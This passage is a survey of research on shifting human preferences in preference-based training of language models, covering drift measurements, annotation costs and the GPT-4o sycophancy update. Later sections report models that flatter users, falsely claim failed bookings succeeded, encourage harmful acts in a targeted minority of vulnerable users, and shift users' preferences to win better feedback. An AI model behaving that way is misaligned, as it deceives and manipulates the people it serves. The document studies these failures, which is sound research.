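Here n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features that determine the score, and B is the total amount by which the true preferences may change over the period. For methods that assume fixed preferences, comparable bounds shrink as n^(−1/2). To halve the bound, a developer therefore needs 4 times as many comparisons if preferences are fixed and 16 times as many if they drift, so a developer starting with 10,000 would need 40,000 or 160,000.

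The slower rate comes from balancing two errors. A high γ keeps outdated preferences in the estimate, while a low γ leaves too few effective comparisons to average out the noise. The proof balances them by setting γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T)), so γ is lower when preferences change more. The researchers' small simulation had 8 features and 100 training steps, and the preferences moved a total distance of about 3.1. For these values the formula gives γ ≈ 0.94, which is inside the range that worked well.

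These are upper limits, so they don't prove that drift makes data 4 times less useful at this scale. The researchers note that an earlier method for noisy labels has the same n^(−1/4) rate. Ordinary DPO's faster rate holds only if preferences stay fixed, so it isn't a way to get by with less data when they drift. The proof also assumes that the score is a weighted sum of known features, that the developer knows B in advance, and that every time step contains some data. B is the hardest of these to obtain in practice, because nobody knows how much preferences will change.

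Weighting the comparisons leaves the reference model unchanged, and the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to it. If the reference model was trained on older preferences, it may limit how well the new model adapts to current ones. *ATLAS* (2026) analyses this in a simplified setting with a fixed list of possible answers. In that setting, replacing the reference model regularly makes the total loss grow more slowly than time, while a fixed reference can add a steady loss at every step. The paper presents this as a stylised result that does not fully describe how language models train.

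### What real votes show

Measurements of drift in real comparison data are scarce. The largest is in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which uses votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors to the site write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Some of the models never changed during that time, because the company had published a fixed version or because anyone could download the model. The paper keeps the 1,260,967 votes in which both models were fixed and compares how people voted on the same pair over time.

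| Outcome | Change per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "Both are bad", same pair of models | +1.71 |
| "Both are bad", same voter | +1.90 |
| "Both are bad", same voter and same pair of models | +2.30 |
| "Both are bad", each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | +1.25 |
| Tie, same pair of models | −0.09 |
| Stronger model's share of votes that chose a winner, 2024 only | 0.00 |

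On average, 17.1% of the votes were for "both are bad", so a rise of 1.71 points a month is large. The rise also appeared in a simpler check of the 14 pairs of models that people had judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts barely reduced the rise, to 1.63 points, so harder questions seem to explain little of it. On easy English prompts the rise was 1.30 points. It also appeared within the same voter, so a change in who was voting can't explain all of it. New voters were stricter too, even on their first recorded vote. However, the log identifies voters by network address, so it may count several people as one voter or one person as several.

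The choice between the two answers was much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that chose a winner. This share showed no trend, though a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over the 7.4 months is within the statistical uncertainty. The share had fallen by as much as 9.4 points in the months after May 2023, when the data begin, and later recovered about half of that. However, the months of the decline had few votes on a small set of early models.

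This is fairly good news for training on comparisons, since a forced choice between two answers records which one is better, not whether either is good enough. Labels such as "acceptable" or "harmful", and ratings on a fixed scale, are more sensitive to this drift. A developer who pools such labels or ratings from 2023 and 2024 is mixing two standards. Telling annotators to declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better might cause a similar problem, because what counts as significant could shift.

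The stable win rate doesn't show that tastes stayed the same, though. A stronger model is probably better in many ways at once, so it could keep winning even if people came to care less about length and more about accuracy. Changes for different pairs of models could also cancel out in the average. The log contains no prompts or answers, so Chen and colleagues could not check whether people would now choose differently between the same two answers, and a reward model has to predict such choices.

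The cause of the stricter standard is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues think that people got used to better models and judged the old ones against them. The average quality of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time, so the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months. A change in who used the site may also have contributed. On 7 August 2024, daily traffic jumped from about 5,800 to 7,500 comparisons, and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped too. Without that final week, the share rises by 1.56 points a month overall.

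The drift was similar across models, so it can be corrected for. For each of 18 often-judged models, the researchers used pairs that did not include that model to estimate the monthly change, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Developers could do something similar by including the same pairs of answers in every new batch of comparisons. If annotators' choices on those pairs begin to change, the older data is going out of date. This would measure drift in preferences between answers directly and give developers some basis for choosing γ.

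### Whether the latest choice is the right one

Discounting old comparisons assumes that people's latest choices are the ones to learn from. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how much moral preferences change over days. They showed people pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Within two weeks, 404 participants completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled.

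On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when the two patients' advantages were more evenly balanced, and slightly less consistent when they had taken longer to decide.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The change was largest among the 153 people who were unstable by both measures. For them, a model trained on one session predicted later choices less and less accurately in three of the four cases. News and culture are unlikely to have changed much in two weeks, so these results are mostly evidence of changes in people's own judgements.

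About half the participants, 196 people, used fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later choices are better evidence of their views. Or they may have been tired and looked only at the most important details, in which case the earlier choices are better evidence. NS-DPO would give the most weight to the later choices in either case.

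Keswani and colleagues argue that discounting older choices, as Son and colleagues do, suits legitimate changes of mind, while methods that tolerate noisy labels suit lapses of attention. They found that choices alone, even hundreds from one person, are usually not enough to tell which has happened, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons. When a fact changes, such as who is president, the later choice is clearly the one to follow. This is less clear for a moral question or a passing fashion in how assistants write.

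### Inferring preferences from a few recent choices

Retraining a model each time preferences change is slow, and collecting new comparisons for it costs money. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, propose a reward model that infers preferences from a few recent choices. They train it once, on choices by many kinds of people. A developer then gives it some recent choices by a person or group and a new pair of options, and it predicts which option they would choose. If preferences change, the developer replaces the examples without retraining the model.

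In the simplest version of the network, the prediction is

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(average over the examples of z × similarity)

where z is +1 or −1, depending on which option the person chose in that example. The similarity compares the difference between the two options in the example with the difference between the two new ones. Training determines how the network measures similarity, and after that the measure is fixed.

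Sun and colleagues prove that this network's predicted probabilities can stay wrong for some people even with unlimited examples. Suppose the only feature is whether an answer cites a source, and that a citation raises one person's score for an answer by 1 point and another person's by 3. When one answer cites a source and the other doesn't, the average of z is 0.46 for the first person and 0.91 for the second, which is only about twice as high although the preference is three times as strong. If the network multiplies the average by 2.16, it is right about the first person but estimates only 1.96 points for the second. It then predicts that the second person chooses the answer with a source 88% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. With several features, the errors can also change which answer the network expects a person to choose.

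The proof of this limit covers only a network with one layer of a simplified kind of attention, though the paper's introduction presents it as a limit on any network that sees only binary choices. In the example, an average of 0.91 can only come from a preference of about 3 points, so a method that applies the right non-linear function can recover the preference, as ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting does. The same holds with many features, provided the examples vary in all of them.

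Sun and colleagues' remedy, in *ResponseRank* (2025), is to record how long each choice takes. The paper links this time to the strength of the preference with the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, then chooses. "Drift" here means the steady push towards the better option, not a change in preferences. When the preference is stronger, evidence builds up faster and the person decides sooner. In the paper's version, with time in arbitrary units, the expected time is 0.23 for a 1-point preference and 0.15 for a 3-point one. Dividing half the average choice by the average time then gives back 1 and 3. With this ratio in place of the choice alone, even the simple network can reach the right answer.

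The averages matter because one person's choice on one pair, and the time they take to make it, are very noisy. The proof therefore assumes that many people with the same preferences judge each example. The researchers tested the method on simulated people and on an existing study in which 42 participants chose between pairs of foods. The table shows how often a small GPT-2 model predicted the choice correctly.

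| Test | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people, similar to those in training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated people, unlike those in training | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food choices by new people, 4 examples | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| Food choices by new people, 8 examples | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Food choices by new people, 16 examples | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times helped most with unfamiliar simulated people, whose times came from the same model of decision-making that the method assumes. The gains were smaller on real food choices, even with an advantage that an assistant would rarely have, since every participant had already rated all the foods. The new people were also different participants, rather than the same people after their preferences had changed. For the method to follow drift, someone still has to notice the change and collect examples from after it.

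Response times could also help when a developer has a new batch of comparisons from anonymous annotators. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that choices and times together can recover a group's average strength of preference, even if each person makes only one choice. In the college example, 20 students who badly needed information about the grant lost to 80 who were slightly annoyed by it. The 20 would have decided much faster, and the method would count their preference as stronger. The proof assumes that everyone requires the same amount of evidence before choosing, because otherwise a careful annotator with a strong preference could look the same as a hasty one with a weak preference.

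Echenique and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on choices between rewards at different times. Neither they nor Sun and colleagues have shown that it works on answers from language models. Reading two long answers may take minutes, depending mostly on their length and the annotator's reading speed. An annotator may also stop to check a fact or answer the phone. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably. Echenique and colleagues say that the standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include response times, and recommend that developers start recording them because it costs almost nothing.

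## Preferences that change through use of the system

Using an assistant can change people's preferences. Someone who likes a travel plan when they first read it may think less of it after the trip, because they have learned more about the plan. Many conversations with an assistant can also change what a person wants, so that they come to like answers they would once have rejected. Annotators usually judge each pair of answers once, right after reading it, so their preference data show neither change.

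### Judging an answer again after acting on it

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension that runs alongside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and asks people to rate the same answer twice. A language model checks whether each conversation fits one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework. If it does, a small window asks the user to rate the answer on five-point scales for trust, accuracy, relevance and other qualities.

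BITE requests a second rating when a related email arrives in the user's Gmail. The email must be on the same topic as the conversation, and more than half of the distinct words in the two texts must appear in both. Someone who asked for advice on a summer trip might get the second request when the booking confirmation arrives. The user sees the old question and answer in a window and is asked whether the conversation influenced the decision and whether they would now rate it differently.

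Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework or assignments. In 71 cases the participant gave a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first.

| Quality | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
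| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Most revisions were unfavourable, but only the change in trust was significant at the usual 0.05 level. The researchers tested five qualities, and five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one such result when nothing has changed. The p-values also suggest that the tests used about one number per participant. If every rating had counted separately, 32 downward revisions against 8 upward ones would give a p-value below 0.001. The p-value of 0.068 for clarity is what the test's usual approximation gives when only four values change, all of them downwards. Counting people instead of ratings is more careful, because one person's ratings tend to be similar, but it means that the finding about trust depends on eight people at most.

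The study also had no comparison group who rated an answer twice without a related email in between, so some of the changes may be the ordinary instability of people's ratings. Someone who starts at 5 out of 5 can only go down. The study may have made people more critical, too. One participant said the repeated questions had made them notice how readily the model affirmed what they said. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call their findings exploratory and say they can't rule out hindsight bias.

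The interviews are more useful for showing why ratings change. One participant had emailed colleagues about a workplace policy, relying on ChatGPT's description, and a colleague replied that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their relevance and accuracy ratings after reading several papers on the same subject. Both still wanted a correct and useful answer, but had learned more about whether they'd got one.

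Such discoveries matter for training on comparisons if they change which of two answers people prefer. If people lower their rating of every answer by the same amount after using it, the comparisons stay the same. BITE collects ratings of single answers, so it can't test whether people's preferences between answers change.

### Feedback after a simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) give a reason to expect the order of preference to change. An evaluator who rates advice on the spot has to guess how following it will turn out, and the advice itself affects the guess. Training on such ratings therefore rewards answers that make people too optimistic.

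In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. The true utility of a purchase is −1 if it fails the customer's requirement and up to 1 if it meets it, depending on the price. Buying nothing has a utility of 0. If a chatbot falsely claims that one of the televisions has 8K, and the customer is 95% sure that this is true, the customer expects a utility of about 0.9 from buying it. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a utility of 0. Once the television arrives, the false answer turns out to be worth −1, which is less than the honest one.

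Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A language model plays the customer, talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. The simulation shows whether the purchase met the customer's requirement, and a language model judge uses that information to compare two conversations. The simulator doesn't use the chatbot's claims when it produces the outcome, so the chatbot can't improve its score by making false ones. This holds even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

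They trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. When the judge gave immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. With hindsight, the two rose together. The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of one of two trained chatbots, across ten scenarios:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
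|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so feedback collected at that point could not have shown which chatbot was better. After the outcome, the ratings differ by more than a point. That gap is large compared with the revisions in BITE, but the scenarios were designed to produce it. Customers couldn't see the products' features, and one false claim was enough to ruin a purchase. The researchers also assigned participants their requirements, and a language model supplied all the training labels. The differences were smaller on TrustLLM, a general set of tests. The average score for avoiding false statements was 0.50 after hindsight training, 0.43 after training on immediate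 feedback and 0.44 before either kind of training.

Hindsight feedback works here because the customer wants 8K both before and after the purchase. Liang and colleagues define utility with the person's preferences held fixed while the outcome unfolds. If the experience changes what the person wants, the later rating may be better informed, or it may reflect the system's influence on the person.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

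A well-known case of training on immediate reactions is an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with or please a user who needs correction.

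OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, which stores information about the user, and brought in fresher data. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

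OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The new model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy and released the model based on users' reactions. If the thumbs signal did contribute to the problem, asking whether users liked the model was likely to miss it for the same reason.

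Retellings of the episode sometimes overstate how certain its cause is. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account published three days later, it called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change, though it had looked beneficial individually, "may have played a part". OpenAI didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so the account supports the view that user feedback contributed, but not that it was the main cause. Thumbs ratings also differ from annotators' comparisons, because people using the product rate single answers rather than choosing between two.

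*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether preference comparisons reward agreement with the user. It uses a language model to grade how far each answer in three public datasets validates the user's claim. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. It was often largest when the user was right and agreeing was therefore correct. But when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the difference was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

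The researchers conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter. A weak preference can still have a strong effect after training. Among the pairs in Anthropic's data where one answer was more agreeable, that answer won 59% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.35. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1), the theoretical optimum would give the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers about 35 times as often as the other, though real training doesn't reach this optimum. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also argues that imperfections in human feedback can make preference training favour agreement over accuracy.

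In 2025, OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested 14 models with a profile of the user placed directly before the question, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. They added the profile to already trained models, so the effect doesn't come from new training.

### A reward that the system can change

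Sycophancy exploits a preference that the user already has. A system can also gain by giving the user a different preference, which is easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, adapt a standard model of decisions over time, the Markov decision process, to describe this. The standard version has a set of states, a set of actions, rules for how each action leads to the next state, and a fixed reward for each step. In their version, the reward also depends on θ, the person's current frame of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rules for what happens next become

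T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability of reaching state s′ and frame of mind θ′ when the system takes action a. Because θ′ depends on a, the system's action can change the function used to score its later actions.

Their main example is a user called Bob. At each step, the system can show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, so seeing one is worth −100 to him. But it also turns him into a believer, for whom each further one is worth +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original view. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to Bob in either case. If Bob scores each step as he feels at that moment, ten steps of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 points, and doing nothing earns 0.

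Training for the highest total score would therefore lead the system to turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories, although nobody asked for that. A developer who assumes Bob's preferences are fixed would see high scores from the second step onwards and conclude that he likes conspiracy theories. Apart from the low first score, the data would look the same if he had always liked them.

The original Bob wants the system never to show him such content, even if he becomes a believer, while the believer wants it always to do so. No behaviour is best by both standards, and the numbers don't determine which Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in another story with the same numbers. For instance, the system might push Bob into a sport that he hates on the first day and loves from the second. Most people would side with the later Bob about the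 sport and with the original Bob about the conspiracy theories.

### Whose judgement should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which version of a person should score the system's behaviour. The table shows what each rule leads to when Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

| Rule | Who scores each step | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | Shows conspiracy theories |
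| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Shows conspiracy theories |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been by then without the system | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step, but the system must not alter how he develops | Nothing |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is at that step, with later steps ignored | Nothing |
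| Privileged reward | One version of Bob, which the developer chooses | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All possible versions of Bob, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Nothing |

The final-reward rule is the most permissive. It scores every step by the person's final preferences, including the step that made him a believer, so a single conspiracy theory already earns +100. The argument for using final preferences is that people often understand their own interests better afterwards, but the rule gives successful manipulation the same credit as better understanding.

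When the system is scored by Bob's initial preferences, it leaves him alone in this case. But if he already believed conspiracy theories when the developer collected his preferences, the system would keep showing them to him and pull him back whenever he began to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would encourage those patterns even if the user was going to question them later.

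The initial-reward rule doesn't always prevent influence either. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet but does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate it, and each further step would be worth −10 to him. Judged by Derek's original preferences, the assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there.

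The natural-shifts rule has the same problem, since Derek would have kept his ambition if he had never used the assistant. It also ignores any improvement the assistant brings about. If a student learns to enjoy mathematics through a good tutor, the rule still evaluates the system by the tastes the student would have had without it. The constrained rule excludes influence altogether, and so forbids most of what a tutor or therapist is for. In most of the paper's examples, it permits only doing nothing.

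Myopic reward leaves out an action's effects on later steps. Bob is safe under it only while he dislikes conspiracy theories, because once he believes them, the system gives him what he wants at every step. Myopic reward also favors clickbait, which gets attention now but reduces the user's trust later.

Under the privileged rule, the developer decides which version of the person is right. Keswani and colleagues suggest a similar rule for moral questions, where the system follows the preference that the person considers right on reflection. Somebody still has to find out what that preference is, and a system that follows it can push the person away from it, as in the example of Derek's ambition.

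Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, a rule that allows the system to influence people only if every version of them would accept the result. Among the behaviours that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved for any version without making things worse for another. Any conspiracy theory makes things worse for the original Bob, so the system does nothing. But the rule would also let the version of a smoker who wants to keep smoking veto a programme that helps people quit.

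These examples prove that each rule fails somewhere, but not how often. They also assume that the system already knows how each version of a person would score everything, which is far more than any preference dataset contains. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best behaviour will work everywhere, but note that people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

They place ordinary RLHF for language models closest to final reward, because annotators judge the answers after reading them. An answer that flatters them, sounds authoritative or hides information can win by changing their judgement. The comparison is loose, because an annotator spends only minutes on an answer and the reward model stays fixed during training, so training doesn't reward the language model for changing its later users. That changes when developers retrain on feedback from people who have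 been using the system, as OpenAI did with the thumbs signal. Retraining wouldn't undo the influence, because Bob, having come to believe in conspiracy theories, would ask for more of them.

### Models trained on feedback from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests how repeated training on user feedback changes a language model. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users marked its answers as good or bad. The researchers trained the model on those marks and repeated the cycle.

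In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. The model began to encourage them within a few rounds. In another, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. When users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead. The model strongly agreed with users who asked political questions, however extreme their views.

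The researchers then made most of the therapy users give sensible feedback. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice. It could tell them apart by background details, such as being gullible or dependent on the therapist. If the training had pooled everyone's choices into one score per answer, the 98% would have outvoted the 2%. Because the conversation contained information about the user, the model could get good feedback from both groups. Giving a reward model information about each annotator helps it represent minorities, but a model with the same information about its users can also find the few who reward bad behaviour.

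Most of the countermeasures worked poorly. Replacing up to 75% of the training data with ordinary safety data did little to reduce the behaviour, but it improved the model's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could hide the problem. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped claiming false successes and began to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

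The main weakness is that the researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions, including those to reward harmful answers. The experiments show that a model will learn to get such feedback if some users give it, but not what share of real people would. Most of the cases also fall short of Bob's. The therapy and political users already wanted what the model gave them, and the model deceived the booking users about a fact. Only the users who were undecided about something harmful came to choose differently, and the researchers call that set-up unrealistic because the harmful choice always led to a good experience and better ratings. Conversations lasted one or two turns, so the users' tastes had no time to change.

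Evidence from real people has accumulated since then, but it covers only parts of the loop. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more often, including when users mentioned manipulation or deception. Sycophantic answers also made people trust the model more. The paper concludes that people may return more often to a model that agrees with them, and that their positive feedback can then make the next version more agreeable. The study shows that answers can affect the people who later rate them, but it did not train a model on those ratings. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a whole population, where people's connections and differences also affect how values change.

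### Shorter horizons and limits on influence

A common reply is that a system can't gain from changing people if its training counts only the next moment. The number of future steps that count is called the planning horizon. The reply holds for Bob. If he scores each step as he feels at that moment, showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 over one step and 0 over two, which is no better than doing nothing. The total becomes positive only from the third step onwards, when it reaches +100.

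Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two frames of mind, where the system can move the person from one to the other but not back. If the person's average score after the change is higher than the best average the system could reach without it, then beyond some horizon the best policy is always to change them. A short horizon can also keep a system from learning slow forms of influence. If it takes ten steps to win someone over, a system trained on three-step conversations gets no feedback on the result.

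But a system with a short horizon also misses the later harm its influence does. Suppose a good video is worth 6 points to a viewer, and clickbait is worth 10 the first time but only 3 after that, because the viewer has stopped trusting the site. A system that looks one step ahead picks the clickbait. A system that looks five steps ahead would avoid it, because clickbait is worth 22 points over that period and good videos are worth 30. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. And if the person judges the result at the end, a single step is enough to reward manipulation, as it was for the believer who approved of his own conversion.

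The experiments don't show how much the horizon matters. Williams and colleagues got their harmful behaviour with horizons of one or two turns, so a short horizon did not prevent flattery or false claims. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no clear increase in harmful behaviour. This is only weak evidence that long horizons are safe, because they report that training became unstable at that length and think their method optimised too poorly to find longer strategies.

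Developers can wait longer before having an answer judged without rewarding the system for changing the judge's preferences. Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation counts later outcomes, which exposes the false claim about the television, and the simulated customer's wish for 8K stays the same throughout. When real users give their verdict weeks later, their preferences may have changed in the meantime, so the system can be rewarded for changing them. Gebreegziabher and colleagues avoid the issue by leaving open which of a user's ratings is correct, but a developer who trains on those ratings has to decide.

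*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the amount of influence directly. It measures how far a person's preferences move at each step, for instance as the distance between the old and new probabilities of choosing each option. No step may exceed a maximum, δ_max, and the total over a period may not exceed a budget, B. This allows some influence, so a tutor could still teach. But the limits treat a student's new love of mathematics and Bob's conversion the same way, and the paper accepts that the right baseline depends on culture and a person's stage of development.

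Such a cap also needs a reliable measurement of what people prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed in a small test that people often fail to repeat their own choices even when nobody has tried to change their minds. A cap based on a few choices per person would count much of this inconsistency as influence. To subtract it, a developer would have to ask the same questions of similar people who don't use the system, and repeat this every period.

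## What human comparisons cost and how many are needed

Repeating the same questions to check for drift or influence means paying people again. The price of a comparison depends mainly on who makes it and how long it takes. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, $18 an hour to judge answers of about 50 words. They got 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings for $1,000, or about 17 cents per judgement, which pays for about 33 seconds of work at that wage.

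In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) paid raters $12 an hour. The raters read part of a conversation, scored two answers on a slider and then said which they preferred. This took 79 seconds on average, which comes to 26 cents per comparison. Raters who heard the same answers read aloud took 136 seconds, or 45 cents.

Developers who buy from data companies pay more. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human comparison at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a language model costs less than a cent. Expertise probably explains much of the range in human prices. If a specialist earns $100 an hour and needs ten minutes to check two long answers, the comparison costs about $17 before the data company adds its margin. Experts are also scarce, so buyers who want comparisons on mathematics or code have to book them weeks ahead.

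Such prices are hard to check against what the large laboratories pay, because the laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders also don't know how the laboratories balance human and AI labels in their latest models. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model comes with all of its human preference data and a description of how its developers collected it.

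### How much data developers have collected

Developers have published more about the size of their datasets than about the price. A token in this table is a word or part of a word.

| Dataset | Year | Comparisons | Average length of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | 2020 | 176,625 | 35 tokens |
| OpenAI, answers researched on the web | 2021 | 13,333 | 189 tokens |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 2022 | 122,387 | 88 tokens |
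| Anthropic, harmlessness | 2022 | 43,966 | 46 tokens |
| Meta, for Llama 2 | 2023 | 1,418,091 | 234 tokens |

Meta published the size of each batch of comparisons for Llama 2 but not the price, so any outside estimate of the total cost depends on an assumed price per comparison. At Lambert's 2026 prices of $1 to $10 per comparison, the data would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million. A total of $8 million would mean $5.64 per comparison.

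Meta received the comparisons in weekly batches. The first had 5,561 comparisons and the fourteenth and last had 249,356, because Meta kept adding annotators and they became faster with practice. At 79 seconds per comparison, the last batch would have taken about 140 people working full-time for a week. The real number was probably higher, since annotators also wrote the prompts and held conversations of about four turns. At five minutes per comparison, the batch would have taken about 520 people.

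### Why one label per item is often too few

Bansal and colleagues had four workers judge each of 500 pairs. They compared the majority verdict of three workers with the fourth worker's verdict, counting half a point when only one of the two was a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, so a single label is weak evidence of what other people would choose.

Broukhim and colleagues measured how many raters it takes to get a dependable score. They had eight to ten people rate each answer to 100 prompts from the PRISM dataset, with separate groups for text and audio. Their measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters. If ρ is this share for one rater, the share for the average of k raters is

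k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

By a common convention, a value below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and 0.75 to 0.9 is good. The study found a ρ of 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. The formula then gives these values:

| Raters per answer | Text | Audio | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 1× |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 3× |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 4× |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 9× |

Broukhim and colleagues conclude that moderate reliability takes three to four raters and that nine give good reliability for audio and nearly good reliability for text. At the study's wage, nine raters cost $2.37 per pair of written answers and $4.08 per pair of spoken ones. The 95% interval for ρ on text runs from 0.17 to 0.30, so good reliability for text could take anywhere from 8 to 15 raters.

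The result also concerns scores on a slider, not choices between answers. A strict rater who scores every answer 20 points lower than other raters do lowers the intraclass correlation but would make the same choices. Choices might therefore need fewer raters. But ratings and choices can disagree. When Bansal and colleagues converted people's ratings of single answers into comparisons, counting equal ratings as ties, these differed from the direct comparisons in 58% of cases.

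Suppose each annotator choosing between two answers independently picks the one most people prefer 70% of the time. A majority of three is then right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of nine 90%. Going from one annotator to three therefore triples the cost and adds about 8 correct labels per 100.

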